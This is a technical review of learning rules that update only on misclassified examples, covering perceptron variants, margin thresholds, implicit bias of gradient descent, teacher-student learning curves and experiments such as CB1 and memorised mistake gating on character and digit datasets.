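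The first row follows from a short calculation. Just before the final correction, the example being corrected has a score margin of zero or less. The correction raises that margin by at most ηR², so the example ends up at most ηR²/|w| from the boundary. If the weights start at a length of about 1 and stay near it, a learning rate of 0.001 puts the example at most about 0.001 from the boundary. If the weights start at zero, |w| is proportional to η, so the learning rate cancels. The same limit applies to gated logistic regression because its corrections are no larger than the perceptron's.

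As the learning rate rises, the margin perceptron's guaranteed margin falls steadily, but its actual margin doesn't. At a rate of 10, the rule corrects each example once and happens to end near the best weights. At 200, the correction on A also raises B's score margin to 2, so the rule stops where the perceptron would.

Pache and van Rossum based their picture of fragile solutions on a classifier with two weights, trained on two clouds of points with a learning rate of 0.001 from three non-zero starting points. Pure mistake gating stopped at the edge of the region of weights that classify everything correctly. They note that from one starting point, a slight further change in the weights would have caused a large drop in accuracy. This is fragility to changes in the weights, but in a linear classifier it is closely tied to fragility to changes in the input. A point with score margin m changes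 class if, in the worst direction, the weights move by m/|x| or the input moves by m/|w|. With a learning rate this small, gating could hardly have stopped anywhere but the edge, so the result is weak evidence about gating with larger steps.

### Losses that never reach zero

Ordinary training on the logistic loss continues after the last mistake. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, on separable data and with a small enough learning rate, gradient descent over the whole training set moves the boundary towards the one with the largest margin. The result holds for any starting weights, even though the loss has no term for the geometric margin.

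This happens because the loss has an exponential tail, so a correct example with a large score margin m produces an update of strength about e^(−m). Suppose the weights have length 10 and two examples lie 0.5 and 1 from the boundary. Their score margins are 5 and 10, and the nearer example's update is about 150 times as strong. When the weights reach length 20, it is about 22,000 times as strong. Late updates are therefore almost entirely sums of the nearest examples, known as support vectors. These updates move the boundary away from whichever example is closest, and they balance only when the boundary has the largest possible margin.

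The same tail makes the process very slow. Each step adds an amount proportional to e^(−m) to the margin, so raising m by one more unit takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the previous unit did. The weights therefore grow only as the logarithm of the number of steps t:

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ points in the best direction, scaled so that the nearest examples have a score margin of 1. The remainder ρ persists but stays bounded for almost all data sets, so its share of the total shrinks as 1/ln t. Halving the error in direction can therefore require squaring the number of steps.

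The effect is clear when the numbers of examples are unequal, as with 100 copies of (1, 0) and one copy of (0, 1), all labelled +1. With the exponential loss e^(−m), which has the same tail as logistic loss, the weights in the limit of small steps from zero are ln(100t + 1) and ln(t + 1), where t is now the learning rate times the number of steps.

| t | Weights | Margin | Share of best margin | Total loss |
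|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | (11.5, 6.9) | 0.515 | 73% | 0.002 |
| 1 million | (18.4, 13.8) | 0.600 | 85% | 0.000002 |
| 1 trillion | (32.2, 27.6) | 0.651 | 92% | 0.000000000002 |

The loss becomes negligible long before the margin gets close to its best value. On the same data, the perceptron makes two corrections, one for each distinct input, and stops at weights (1, 1) with the best margin of 0.707. One correction is enough to classify all 100 copies correctly, so they have no further influence. Updating on correct examples reaches the best margin in the limit, but in any realistic number of steps it can leave a smaller margin than the perceptron does.

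Soudry and colleagues warn that someone who stops training when the test loss rises may stop too early. As the weights slowly grow, a test example on the wrong side of the boundary incurs more loss, so the average test loss can rise while the test error is still falling. In their small experiments, adding momentum to gradient descent left the final direction of the weights unchanged, but Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, settled on a different boundary.

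Later work removed the condition on the learning rate. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that gradient descent approaches the largest margin at a rate of 1/ln t for any constant learning rate, including those large enough to make the loss oscillate. This seems to conflict with Tyurin's result that large steps turn logistic regression into a batch perceptron, which stops as soon as it has separated the data.

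One of Tyurin's examples resolves the conflict. It has two inputs, (1, −1) with label +1 and (−1, −4) with label −1, for which the best margin is 1. With a learning rate of 100, two steps from zero bring the weights to about (100, 25), which classify both inputs correctly with a margin of 0.73. The score margins are then 75 and 200, so even the nearer example has an update strength of only about 3 × 10⁻³³. In exact arithmetic, the boundary would still move slowly towards the best position. But standard double precision keeps only about 16 significant digits, so adding such a small number would leave the weights unchanged. Logistic regression with very large steps can therefore stop as abruptly as the perceptron, even though the theorem about its eventual margin is true.

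Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that 1/ln t is the best convergence rate a fixed learning rate can achieve for a broad family of losses. For the exponential loss, they improved it to ln t/√t by enlarging the steps as the gradient shrinks. Ignoring constants, that is 0.014 instead of 0.072 after a million steps. One way to enlarge the steps is to divide each gradient by the current loss. The update then becomes a weighted average of the training examples. The worst-classified example gets more and more of the weight, so late in training the update closely resembles Krauth and Mézard's rule.

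### A margin that grows with the scores

A fixed threshold on the score margin has less effect as the weights grow, so for perceptrons with three or more classes, Rachkovskij and colleagues use a threshold that grows with the scores.

Each class has its own weights and score. The rule updates the weights unless the correct class's score exceeds the highest rival score by at least α times the size of the correct class's score. With α = 0.2, scores of 10 for the correct class and 8.5 for its rival trigger an update, because the gap is 1.5 and the rule requires 2. Scores of 100 and 85 also trigger one, because the required gap grows to 20. A fixed threshold of 1 would accept both pairs. The update adds the input to the correct class's weights and subtracts it from the rival's, as is standard with several classes.

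The stricter demand weakens the guarantee that training will stop. Rachkovskij and colleagues prove a mistake bound of (2 − α)R²/(γ² − αR²), where γ is now the smallest gap between the correct class's score and any rival's under some set of weights of total length 1. The bound holds only if α is below γ²/R², which is 0.01 when R = 1 and γ = 0.1. Training may still stop with a larger α, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

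They acknowledge that the rule also misses some near-ties. If the correct class scores 0.01 and its best rival −0.01, the gap of 0.02 is larger than any fraction of 0.01, so no update follows even though the scores are almost equal. With two classes and weights starting at zero, each correction would keep the two sets of weights exact opposites, so their scores would always have opposite signs. The multiplicative margin would then never trigger an extra update, and the rule would behave like the ordinary perceptron, including on A and B.

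With more classes, accuracy improved, sometimes by a lot. The table gives test accuracy on artificial data with three classes. The support vector machines (SVMs) used default settings and learned to separate each class from all the others.

| Input numbers | Training examples per class | Perceptron | Multiplicative margin, best α | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 78.7% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 92.7% | 96.1% | 87.3% |
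| 2 | 500 | 95.8% | 99.3% | 86.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 52.1% | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| 10 | 50 | 65.7% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 500 | 82.6% | 92.4% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 86.7% | 89.5% | 79.9% |

These gains are somewhat overstated because the table uses the value of α that did best on the test data. Accuracy also jumped between neighbouring values of α. With two input numbers and five examples per class, it was 92.6% at α = 0.3 but 87.4% at α = 0.4. Still, with ten input numbers, the gain shrinks steadily from about 30 percentage points to 3 as data are added. This fits the geometry, because a few examples leave a wide gap in which the perceptron may put its boundary almost anywhere, and more examples narrow the gap.

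On real data, Rachkovskij and colleagues also chose α by cross-validation, which uses only the training set. They ranked nine classifier set-ups on five data sets of fetal heart traces, phone motion sensor readings, spoken letters and hand gestures. With a bias term and the original inputs, the multiplicative rule had a mean rank of 2.4, the same as the SVM, and the perceptron had a mean rank of 4.0. On the two gesture data sets, which have 78,504 and 119,065 training examples, the perceptron tied with the multiplicative rule for first place.

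## Exact calculations of how fast each rule learns

Mistake bounds cover the worst possible data, so they give little idea of how quickly a rule learns on typical data. In the 1980s and 1990s, physicists calculated the exact test error for very large perceptrons with random inputs. They found that a rule that updates only on mistakes can be the slowest or the fastest of the standard rules, depending on its step size.

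### A teacher and a student

The model has two perceptrons, a teacher and a student. The teacher has fixed weights and labels random inputs, and the student adjusts its weights to match those labels. Each input has N entries, each chosen independently as 1/√N or −1/√N, so its length is 1. In the simplest version, called online learning, the student uses each example only once.

If the two weight vectors are at an angle θ, the student and teacher disagree only on inputs that fall between their boundaries. Random inputs favour no direction in the plane of the two vectors, so

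test error = θ/π.

An angle of 90° gives an error of 50%, which is no better than guessing, and an angle of 18° gives 10%. The length of the student's weight vector doesn't affect its answers.

From here on, α is the number of examples per weight, so α = 5 means 5,000 examples for a student with 1,000 weights. As the number of weights N grows, the random differences between training sets average out, and the error approaches a fixed function of α. Mace and Coolen, in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons*, derived these functions for several rules and found that simulations with 1,000 weights matched them almost perfectly.

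### Three rules, three speeds

Each rule adds ηgyx to the weights, and the rules differ only in g. Hebb's rule sets g to 1 on every example, so it is the same as forced learning. The perceptron rule sets g to 1 on mistakes and 0 otherwise. The AdaTron rule also sets g to 0 on correctly classified examples, but on a mistake it sets g to −m, the size of the wrong score. This makes the AdaTron rule gradient descent on half the square of the perceptron loss.

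With inputs of length 1, an AdaTron step at η = 1 puts the misclassified example on the boundary. At η = 2, the example ends up as far on the right side as it was on the wrong side.

The table gives the test error of each rule for large α, with η = 1 for the AdaTron. The last three columns are calculated from the formulas.

| Rule | Updates on | Test error | At α = 100 | At α = 10,000 | α needed for 1% error |
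|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebb | Every example | 0.40/α^(1/2) | 4.0% | 0.40% | 1,600 |
| Perceptron | Mistakes | 0.28/α^(1/3) | 6.0% | 1.3% | 21,500 |
| AdaTron | Mistakes | 1.5/α | 1.5% | 0.015% | 150 |

A hundredfold increase in data cuts the error by a factor of 10 for Hebb's rule, 4.6 for the perceptron and 100 for the AdaTron. Skipping correct examples can't explain this ranking on its own, because the AdaTron and the perceptron both do it, yet they rank first and last.

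The order is different early in training. Inoue and Nishimori found in *On-Line AdaTron Learning of Unlearnable Rules* that Hebb's rule is fastest at first and the AdaTron is slowest.

### Why the perceptron falls behind

The result for Hebb's rule follows from a short argument in Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*. The weights start at zero, with η = 1, and each update has a part along the teacher's weights and a part at right angles to them. The part along the teacher's weights always points in the same direction as those weights and has an average length of √(2/(πN)), so after αN examples these parts add up to α√(2N/π).

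The sideways parts point in random directions, so they form a random walk. Each is almost 1 long, and after αN steps the walk has typically travelled √(αN). The angle θ therefore satisfies

tan θ = √(αN) / (α√(2N/π)) = √(π/(2α)).

For large α, θ is close to its tangent, and dividing by π gives an error of 1/√(2πα), or about 0.40/√α.

The perceptron's updates become less useful as the student improves, because its mistakes are then on inputs close to the teacher's boundary. Correcting one of these mistakes barely moves the weights along the teacher's direction, but the part of the correction perpendicular to that direction still has a length of almost 1. The error can keep falling only if the weight vector gets longer, so that each update turns it through a smaller angle.

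Under Hebb's rule, the length of the weights grows in proportion to α. Under the perceptron rule, it grows only as α^(1/3), and at α = 10,000 Hebb's weights are about 800 times as long. Novikoff's proof relies on slow growth, but here it keeps the steps too large relative to the weights for the student to settle. Changing a constant η doesn't help, because the weights scale by the same factor.

The perceptron rule does better when the rules are compared by number of updates. It updates only on mistakes, which can be counted by adding up its error rate as α grows. To reach 1% error, it processes about 21,500 examples per weight but updates on only about 320 of them, while Hebb's rule updates on all 1,600 of its examples. The perceptron rule therefore needs about 13 times as much data but makes a fifth as many weight changes. This is worthwhile when data are plentiful and weight changes use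 a lot of energy, as Pache and van Rossum suggest they do in animals.

The perceptron never stops making mistakes in this model. As more inputs arrive, some fall ever closer to the teacher's boundary, so no fixed margin separates the classes and the mistake bound does not apply.

### Changing the step size

The perceptron learns much faster if its steps shrink at the right rate. Mace and Coolen set η in proportion to the length of the weight vector divided by α, and the error became 4/(πα), or about 1.27/α. At that rate, 1% error takes about 127 examples per weight instead of 21,500. The best schedule depends on the student's current error, which can be calculated in advance in this model but isn't available in real training. Hebb's rule gains nothing from an optimal schedule when α is large.

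The AdaTron's error is 3/(η(3 − η)α) for a constant η between 0 and 3. It is lowest at η = 1.5, where it equals 1.33/α, slightly worse than the tuned perceptron. At η = 0.01 it is about 100/α, so reaching 1% error takes roughly 10,000 examples per weight, far more than Hebb's rule needs. At η = 3 or above, the student no longer converges on the teacher.

The AdaTron is a perceptron rule with a variable step size. Scaling each perceptron correction so that the length of the weight vector stays the same gives the AdaTron with η = 2. The difference between 0.28/α^(1/3) and 1.5/α therefore comes entirely from step size.

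Mace and Coolen also derived the best possible online rule, whose error is about 0.88/α. At first it resembles Hebb's rule with very large steps, so it learns from every example. Later it approaches the AdaTron with η = 1 and almost ignores correct answers, except in a narrow band around the student's boundary that shrinks in proportion to tan θ. Exactly on the boundary, right and wrong answers get updates of the same size. At the edge of the band, a wrong answer gets an update about 5 times as large as a right answer at the same distance, and at three times that distance the ratio is about 740.

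Another way to choose examples is by their distance from the student's decision boundary alone. *Generalization ability of a perceptron with non-monotonic transfer function* cites a result by Kinzel and Ruján that Hebb's rule converges faster when the student trains only on inputs on that boundary.

### Going over the same examples again

The α^(1/3) law applies to a single pass over new data. If a perceptron instead goes over a fixed set of αN examples until it classifies them all correctly, its test error falls as 1/α. Horner and Kühn give 0.62/α as the average over all perceptrons that fit the training set. At α = 100 this average is 0.62%, compared with 6.0% after one pass over the same number of examples. With Hebb's rule, if the weights start at zero, repeating the examples only multiplies them by a constant, so the error stays at 4.0%.

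The perceptron with the widest margin has an error of 0.57/α, only 8% lower than that of the average perceptron that fits the data. In this model, therefore, a boundary that lies close to some training examples raises test error only slightly. The lowest error any method can achieve is 0.44/α, and reaching it requires a classifier that no single perceptron can represent.

Repeated passes require more computation. Horner and Kühn point out that the perceptron has to retrain on the whole set whenever a new example arrives.

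Averaging also removes much of the random sideways movement. Mace and Coolen found that when each small step averages the corrections over all possible inputs, the perceptron's error falls exponentially with the number of steps, while the errors of the other two rules fall in inverse proportion to it. These results assume unlimited data, so they describe computing time rather than how much a student can learn from a limited set of examples.

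Repeating examples during training makes the mathematics much harder. The score on a repeated example depends partly on earlier updates on that example, so the angle and length of the weights are no longer enough to predict the next step. Heimel and Coolen, in *Supervised Learning with Restricted Training Sets*, derived exact equations that also track how the weights at different times are related and how they respond to small disturbances. Numerical solutions of these equations agreed well with simulations.

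### Wrong labels and imperfect teachers

Mistake-driven rules are more sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose the teacher's label is flipped at random with probability λ, while test error still means disagreement with the teacher's true answer. *On-line learning of non-monotonic rules by simple perceptron* gives the point at which a perceptron with a constant learning rate stops improving. For a teacher that the student could otherwise copy perfectly, this is where

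cos θ = 1 − 2λ.

With 1% of labels flipped, the error never settles below 6.4%, and with 5% flipped the floor is 14.4%.

This floor follows from writing the perceptron's correction as half a Hebb step towards the label minus half a Hebb step towards the student's own answer. The halves cancel when the answer matches the label and add up to a full step when it doesn't. On average, the first half moves the student along the teacher's direction by an amount proportional to 1 − 2λ, because flipped labels cancel some of the correct ones. The second half moves it back by an amount proportional to cos θ. The student stops progressing along the teacher's direction when the two amounts are equal.

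Under Hebb's rule, flipped labels reduce the pull towards the teacher but leave the random walk unchanged. With 5% of labels flipped, the student needs about 23% more examples to reach the same error, and the error still falls to zero. With a perceptron that has a constant learning rate, the error stops falling before it reaches zero. The average update still turns the weights towards the teacher, but the random steps stay too large relative to the weights. The error would keep falling if the steps shrank relative to the weights. Kinzel's statement in *Theory of Interacting Neural Networks* that students using any of the three rules approach the teacher even when noise distorts the examples is therefore too broad.

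A required margin also helps when the labels come from imperfect teachers. In *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Ensemble Teacher Learning*, Hara and Miyoshi studied a student that learns each example from a teacher picked at random from a group of up to eight. Each teacher's weights have a cosine of 0.8 with those of a true teacher, so each mislabels 20.5% of inputs. Under the ordinary perceptron rule, the student's error may temporarily fall below 20.5% but eventually settles there, however many teachers there are.

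Hara and Miyoshi then trained the student as a margin perceptron with threshold κ. At κ = 0 this is the perceptron rule, and as κ grows without limit it becomes Hebb's rule. Even κ = 0.1 let the student do better than its teachers, and larger thresholds helped more. Hebb's rule did best because it moves the student towards the average of the teachers' weights. With eight teachers, that average has an error of about 4%. In this setting, updates on correct answers let the student combine information from teachers that make different mistakes.

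### Teachers the student cannot copy

The fast rates above also depend on the teacher being a perceptron like the student. Inoue and Nishimori tried a teacher that reverses its label whenever the size of its score exceeds a threshold a, measured in standard deviations. With a = 2, it reverses about 4.6% of labels, so no linear student can have an error below about 4.6%.

Hebb's rule approaches this limit. The perceptron rule stops where cos θ is about 0.73, an error of about 28%, and the AdaTron ends up worse still. The reversed labels belong to inputs far from the teacher's boundary, where a good student is most confident. The AdaTron makes its largest corrections on confident mistakes, which is why it learns fastest with clean labels but does worst of the three here.

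Shrinking the steps over time again largely solves the problem. The AdaTron then reaches the lowest possible error for any a above 0.80, although the ideal schedule depends on a, which the student doesn't know. Inoue and Nishimori found a simpler schedule that works without the exact value of a, provided the schedule's overall scale is large enough. *A Simple Perceptron that Learns Non-Monotonic Rules* reports that training only on inputs at the student's boundary also reaches the lowest possible error, except when a is between 0.80 and about 1.18.

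In real images, unlike the model's inputs, pixels are related and a gap may separate the classes. The students here also have no hidden layer, so they can't learn features. Kinzel describes calculations for a student with two hidden units learning from a teacher of the same design. The student's error falls quickly, stays level for a long time while both hidden units do the same job, and approaches zero only after they specialise. This student learns by gradient descent on a continuous output, so the calculation doesn't show whether skipping examples the student already classifies correctly would shorten or lengthen the level period.

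## Experiments that train small networks only on their mistakes

Networks with a hidden layer can learn to classify real images by updating only on their mistakes, but the two groups that tested this most directly disagree about how it affects accuracy. Rimer and Martinez (2006), in *Classification-based objective functions*, report that it improved accuracy on new data, while Pache and van Rossum report that it reduced accuracy. In the fairest of the 2006 comparisons, most of the improvement came from also requiring a margin. Without one, the network beat cross-entropy training by only 0.05 percentage points.

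### A rule that moves only the outputs at fault

Rimer and Martinez called their rule CB1. It trains a network with one output per class, each between 0 and 1, and the highest output gives the network's answer. Ordinary training pushes the correct class's output towards 1 and all the others towards 0. CB1 has no fixed targets. If the answer is right, the weights stay as they are. If it is wrong, CB1 gives each output an error:

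- for the correct class, the highest rival's output minus its own;
- for any rival at or above the correct class, the correct class's output minus its own;
- for every other output, zero.

Backpropagation then passes these errors back through the network as usual. A second version updates until the correct class's output exceeds every other class's by a margin µ, and its target is that gap instead of a tie. At µ = 1, CB1 becomes ordinary squared-error training.

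The table gives the errors for three sets of outputs when class 3 is correct. A positive error raises an output and a negative one lowers it. The first and last rows use Rimer and Martinez's example outputs.

| Outputs for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Squared error | CB1, no margin | CB1, µ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 (right) | −0.1, −0.2, +0.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.1, 0.35, 0.4 (narrowly right) | −0.1, −0.35, +0.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −0.05, +0.05 |
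| 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 (wrong) | −0.1, −0.4, +0.7 | 0, −0.1, +0.1 | 0, −0.2, +0.2 |

Without a margin, CB1's corrections shrink as a misclassified example approaches the boundary, because the correct class's error equals the amount by which it trails. Small steps on that example alone would bring the two outputs ever closer to a tie without reversing their order, although updates on other examples may move it across the boundary. The AdaTron rule behaves the same way when its learning rate is below 1. With a margin of 0.1, CB1's error at a tie is still 0.1, so the margin strengthens the corrections on mistakes as well as adding updates on narrowly correct examples.

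### Results on printed characters

Rimer and Martinez tested CB1 on about 370,000 machine-printed characters in 47 classes. They trained on 277,000, tested on 62,000, and used the remaining 31,000 as a holdout set to decide when to stop training and which version of the network to keep. In one experiment, each class had its own small network with a single output. In the other, one network with 128 hidden units had an output for every class. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

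| Training rule | 47 separate networks | One network |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 97.86% | 98.62% |
| Cross-entropy | 98.10% | 98.91% |
| CB1, no margin | not given | 98.96% |
| CB1, µ = 0.05 | 99.11% | not given |
| CB1, µ = 0.1 | not given | 99.26% |

The paper's main result is the 99.11% in the first column, a full percentage point above cross-entropy. But that comparison combines three changes, because CB1 skipped correct examples, required a margin, and compared the outputs of all 47 networks during training. The networks trained on squared error or cross-entropy each learned independently. Rimer and Martinez present the coordination between networks as one of CB1's advantages, but it is unrelated to whether a network should update on correct examples.

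In the single-network experiment, every rule trains all the outputs together, which removes that difference. CB1's lead over cross-entropy falls to 0.35 percentage points with a margin (about 217 fewer errors on 62,000 characters) and 0.05 points without one (about 31 fewer). Skipping every correct example therefore did no measurable harm, but its benefit was tiny. The benefit was larger with the margin, which returned some of those examples to training.

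Even the ordinary networks skipped some updates. Rimer and Martinez treated any output within 0.1 of its target of 0 or 1 as having no error, so an output of 0.93 for the correct class needed no correction. The experiment therefore compared CB1 with a rule that also stops updating, but much later.

They also tested CB1 on eight small public data sets, where it raised average accuracy from 91.35% with cross-entropy to 92.20%. The version of CB1 built on cross-entropy did better than ordinary cross-entropy on all eight. The largest gain, 3 points, was on sonar echoes from metal cylinders and rocks, but that data set has only 208 examples, so the gain amounts to about six echoes. On a breast cancer data set, they tried margins from 0 to 0.9 and usually got the best accuracy with small margins above zero.

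### The argument from small weights

Rimer and Martinez attribute these gains to smaller weights. Their networks used sigmoid (S-shaped) outputs, which can approach 0 or 1 but never reach either. Training towards those targets therefore keeps enlarging the weights, even on examples the network has already learned. Large weights make the output change sharply as the input changes, which lets the network fit quirks of its training data. They cite a 1998 result by Peter Bartlett that the size of a network's weights can matter more for generalisation than the number of weights.

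In the separate networks, the weights stayed smaller with CB1 than with cross-entropy. They started with an average size of 0.15. After training, the weights into the hidden layer averaged 0.31 with CB1 and 1.43 with cross-entropy, and those into the output averaged 0.74 with CB1 and 4.16 with cross-entropy. Without a margin, CB1 left most outputs close to 0.5, so its mean squared error barely fell during training even as its accuracy rose.

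But small weights don't guarantee a wide geometric margin. CB1 also leaves the correct class's output only slightly above the others, and a small change to the input can erase that difference even if the outputs change slowly. Rimer and Martinez acknowledge that most training examples stay close to the boundary, but they see this as an advantage when some examples are noisy. If an example of one class lies among examples of another, training with squared error pushes the boundary well away from it and into the other class's region. CB1 stops as soon as the example is on the correct side, so the network is more likely to classify new examples nearby correctly.

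For data without strays, they recommend a small margin, which also reduces a problem they call classification oscillation. When examples sit right beside the boundary, correcting one can push others back to the wrong side, and the network must relearn them.

### Pure mistake gating on handwritten digits

Pache and van Rossum also found small weights in their 2023 experiments, but with lower test accuracy. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 to 1,000 units on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Training used one image at a time, with squared error, a learning rate of 0.01 and no momentum.

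Ordinary backpropagation reached 97.5% test accuracy within 10 epochs, or passes through the training images. No network trained with pure mistake gating reached that accuracy in 50 epochs. The smallest network ended at 97.04% and the largest at about 97.1%, so the gated networks misclassified at least 40 more of the 10,000 test images. The gap may have been larger, because the backpropagation runs stopped as soon as they passed 97.5%. At the accuracies that pure gating did reach, the weights moved 2.2 to 4.5 times less in total than with backpropagation.

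The gated networks' training accuracy kept rising towards 100%, while their test accuracy levelled off without falling. Pache and van Rossum take this as a sign that the networks were not overfitting in the usual sense. Their final loss was about ten times that of backpropagation, because they left correct answers unchanged even when the right class scored only slightly above the others. Networks with about 95% accuracy could have a mean squared error of 0.07. If the error is averaged over the ten outputs, a network that outputs zero for every class would score 0.1, which is only slightly worse.

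They explain the lower test accuracy by extending their picture of the two-weight classifier, in which pure gating stopped at the edge of the region of weights that get everything right. In a task with many images, each image has its own such region, and training has to find weights in the overlap of all these regions. The regions for test images are slightly different, so a network at the edge of the overlap for the training images may lie outside the best region for new ones.

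Wrong labels could make this worse. Image 59,915 in MNIST looks like a 7 but is labelled 4. Late in pure gating, when few mistakes remain, an image like this can account for much of the learning. The ordinary 7s around it don't counteract its weight updates until the boundary moves far enough to misclassify them, whereas under backpropagation they continue to contribute.

The explanation is plausible, but the high loss is only indirect evidence for it, because a network with small weights can have a narrow score margin without having a narrow geometric margin.

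In their 2026 experiments, Pache and van Rossum varied the learning rate in a network with 200 hidden units and counted the updates it needed to reach 95%, 96% and 97% test accuracy. Pure gating failed to reach 97% when the learning rate was small. Larger steps overshoot the decision boundary, which they say makes the solution more robust. They also timed pure gating up to 97%, so it can reach that accuracy with a suitable learning rate. Pure gating used slightly fewer updates than memorised mistake gating but needed more passes through the data.

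### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments differ in many ways besides the margin. The table compares the 2006 single-network experiment with the 2023 digit experiments.

| | CB1 | Pure mistake gating |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 277,000, in 47 classes | 60,000, in 10 classes |
| Hidden units | 128 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, with momentum of 0.7 | 0.01, no momentum |
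| Error on a mistake | Gap between the correct class and its rivals | Distance of every output from 0 or 1 |
| End of training | No improvement on the holdout set for 50 epochs | 97.5% test accuracy, or 50 epochs |
| Training accuracy | 99.15% without a margin | Rising towards 100% |

Rimer and Martinez tested the effect of the margin, which accounts for most of CB1's lead in the single network. But the margin can't explain why CB1 without a margin did about as well as cross-entropy, while pure gating did worse than backpropagation.

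Step size is the other difference that has been tested directly. In the 2026 experiments, larger steps helped pure gating reach higher accuracy, and the CB1 networks had a learning rate ten times that of the 2023 digit networks. Their momentum of 0.7 widens the difference further, because repeated updates in the same direction build up to about 3.3 times their original size. But CB1 also has much smaller errors. In the table of example outputs, the correct class's error on a mistake is 0.1 under CB1 and 0.7 under squared error. Rimer and Martinez also tried learning rates from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that the rules compared similarly throughout. Step size alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the results differ.

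The different error signals make the disagreement more puzzling. Pure gating pushes a misclassified example towards targets of 0 and 1, so a single correction can carry it well past the boundary, while CB1 pushes it only as far as a tie. If a boundary close to the training data were enough to harm accuracy, CB1 without a margin should have lost more accuracy than pure gating. Neither group tested this directly by swapping the error signals and keeping everything else the same.

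The amount of training data may matter more. CB1's single network still misclassified 0.85% of its training characters, or about 2,350 examples, when Rimer and Martinez selected it, so it had not run out of mistakes to learn from. The digit networks had a smaller training set and made fewer and fewer mistakes on it, so pure gating had little left to correct. This fits the linear experiments by Rachkovskij and colleagues, in which the benefit of a margin shrank as the training set grew. The explanation is untested for the networks with hidden layers.

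Stopping on a holdout set probably doesn't account for the difference. This helps when a network's accuracy on new data rises and then falls, but the accuracy of the gated digit networks only levelled off, so choosing their best epoch would have gained little. The networks trained on squared error and cross-entropy were also selected on the holdout set, so it did not favour CB1 alone.

CB1 may also have been compared with weaker baselines. With squared error, backpropagation multiplies an output's error by the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. A network with extreme outputs therefore corrects confident mistakes very slowly. Cross-entropy removes this slope at the output, and it beat squared error in both character experiments. Sigmoid units in the hidden layer can still saturate in the same way, but the leaky rectified units in the 2023 digit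 networks do not. CB1 may therefore have gained partly by avoiding saturation, which was less of a problem in the 2023 networks.

Neither comparison shows that correctness is a good way to choose which updates to skip. That would require a control that skips the same number of examples at random. *Progressive Data Dropout* (Shriram M S, Hao and colleagues, 2025) includes such a control for a rule based on confidence, and random skipping usually gave higher accuracy than the rule.

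### Remembering past mistakes

Pache and van Rossum wanted a rule that would avoid pure gating's low accuracy without requiring a margin, since a margin has to be chosen. Memorised mistake gating keeps one true-or-false entry for every training example. All the entries start as false. When the network gets an example wrong, its entry becomes true and stays true for the rest of training. The network updates on every example whose entry is true, even if its current answer is right:

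```
for i, x, label in training_data:
    scores = network(x)
    if argmax(scores) != label: wrong_before[i] = True
    if not wrong_before[i]: continue
    loss(scores, label).backward()
    update_weights()
```

Suppose the network misclassifies a 7 in the first epoch and gets it right in the second. Pure gating then stops training on that image unless the network gets it wrong again. The memorised rule keeps training on it, which moves the boundary further away. Images that the network has never misclassified still need only a forward pass, which calculates the scores. Many of the memorised examples lie near the boundary, where extra distance is most useful. In a two-dimensional test with 500 points, pure gating stopped once it had separated the classes, while the memorised rule produced a boundary similar to backpropagation's.

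However, the memory doesn't guarantee any particular margin. On the earlier pair A and B, a linear classifier that starts from zero weights and sees A first makes a single mistake, on A, so only A enters the memory. Every later update changes the weights along (1, 0), so B stays 0.01 from the boundary. If the classifier sees B first, A stays that close instead. The rule helps only if the classifier once misclassified the examples that need a larger margin.

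On MNIST, the memorised rule reached the accuracies that pure gating had failed to reach at small learning rates. Across their experiments, Pache and van Rossum report 50% to 80% fewer updates than with backpropagation. The average update was larger, because wrong answers produce larger gradients, but the weights still moved less in total.

The saving was greater on Extended MNIST, which has 240,000 training digits. The memorised rule needed 12% as many updates as backpropagation to reach 98% test accuracy, and this percentage was the same for smaller subsets of the data. Pache and van Rossum reported that, in the 2023 experiments on this dataset, a network with 1,000 hidden units matched backpropagation's best accuracy of 99.165% in less than a seventh of the time. Smaller networks became more accurate than their counterparts trained with backpropagation.

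The number of remembered images grew roughly as the square root of the training set size (the exponent was 0.51), so four times as much data led to about twice as many remembered images. This matters for a learner that has to store examples for later practice, as many neuroscientists think the hippocampus does. With a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the exponent rose to 0.67, and four times as much data led to about 2.5 times as many remembered images. The network improves more slowly at the lower rate, so it is shown more images before it can classify them, and it marks them all as mistakes. With extremely small steps, it marks almost every image in the first epoch, and the rule becomes nearly identical to backpropagation.

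To test harder images, Pache and van Rossum blurred the digits. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so the network has to rely on finer differences in brightness. Training took many more epochs, but the memorised rule still needed only about 20% as many updates as backpropagation. The network classified about 90% of images correctly by the end of the first epoch, so most of them never entered the memory. The number of stored images rose from about 8,000 without blurring to about 23,000 with the strongest blur.

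Fewer updates also meant less computing time. On one processor thread, the forward passes for a full epoch took 18.7 seconds and the backward steps took 51.7. An epoch that updates on a tenth of the images would take about 24 seconds instead of 70. The memorised rule usually needed extra epochs but still halved the total time on ordinary digits and cut it to about a quarter on the most blurred ones. It performed about as well as Selective-Backprop, a 2019 method that favours examples with a high loss.

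### Where the memory becomes a burden

A permanent record of mistakes can be a disadvantage when training data are unbalanced. If some classes appear far more often than others, constant updates on the common classes can interfere with what the network has learned about the rest. The memorised rule reduced this interference, but pure gating reduced it more. Pache and van Rossum attribute part of that difference to their set-up, in which images had to be repeated once the imbalance exceeded about 60. Every image in the memory triggered another update each time it reappeared. They suggest clearing the memory from time to time.

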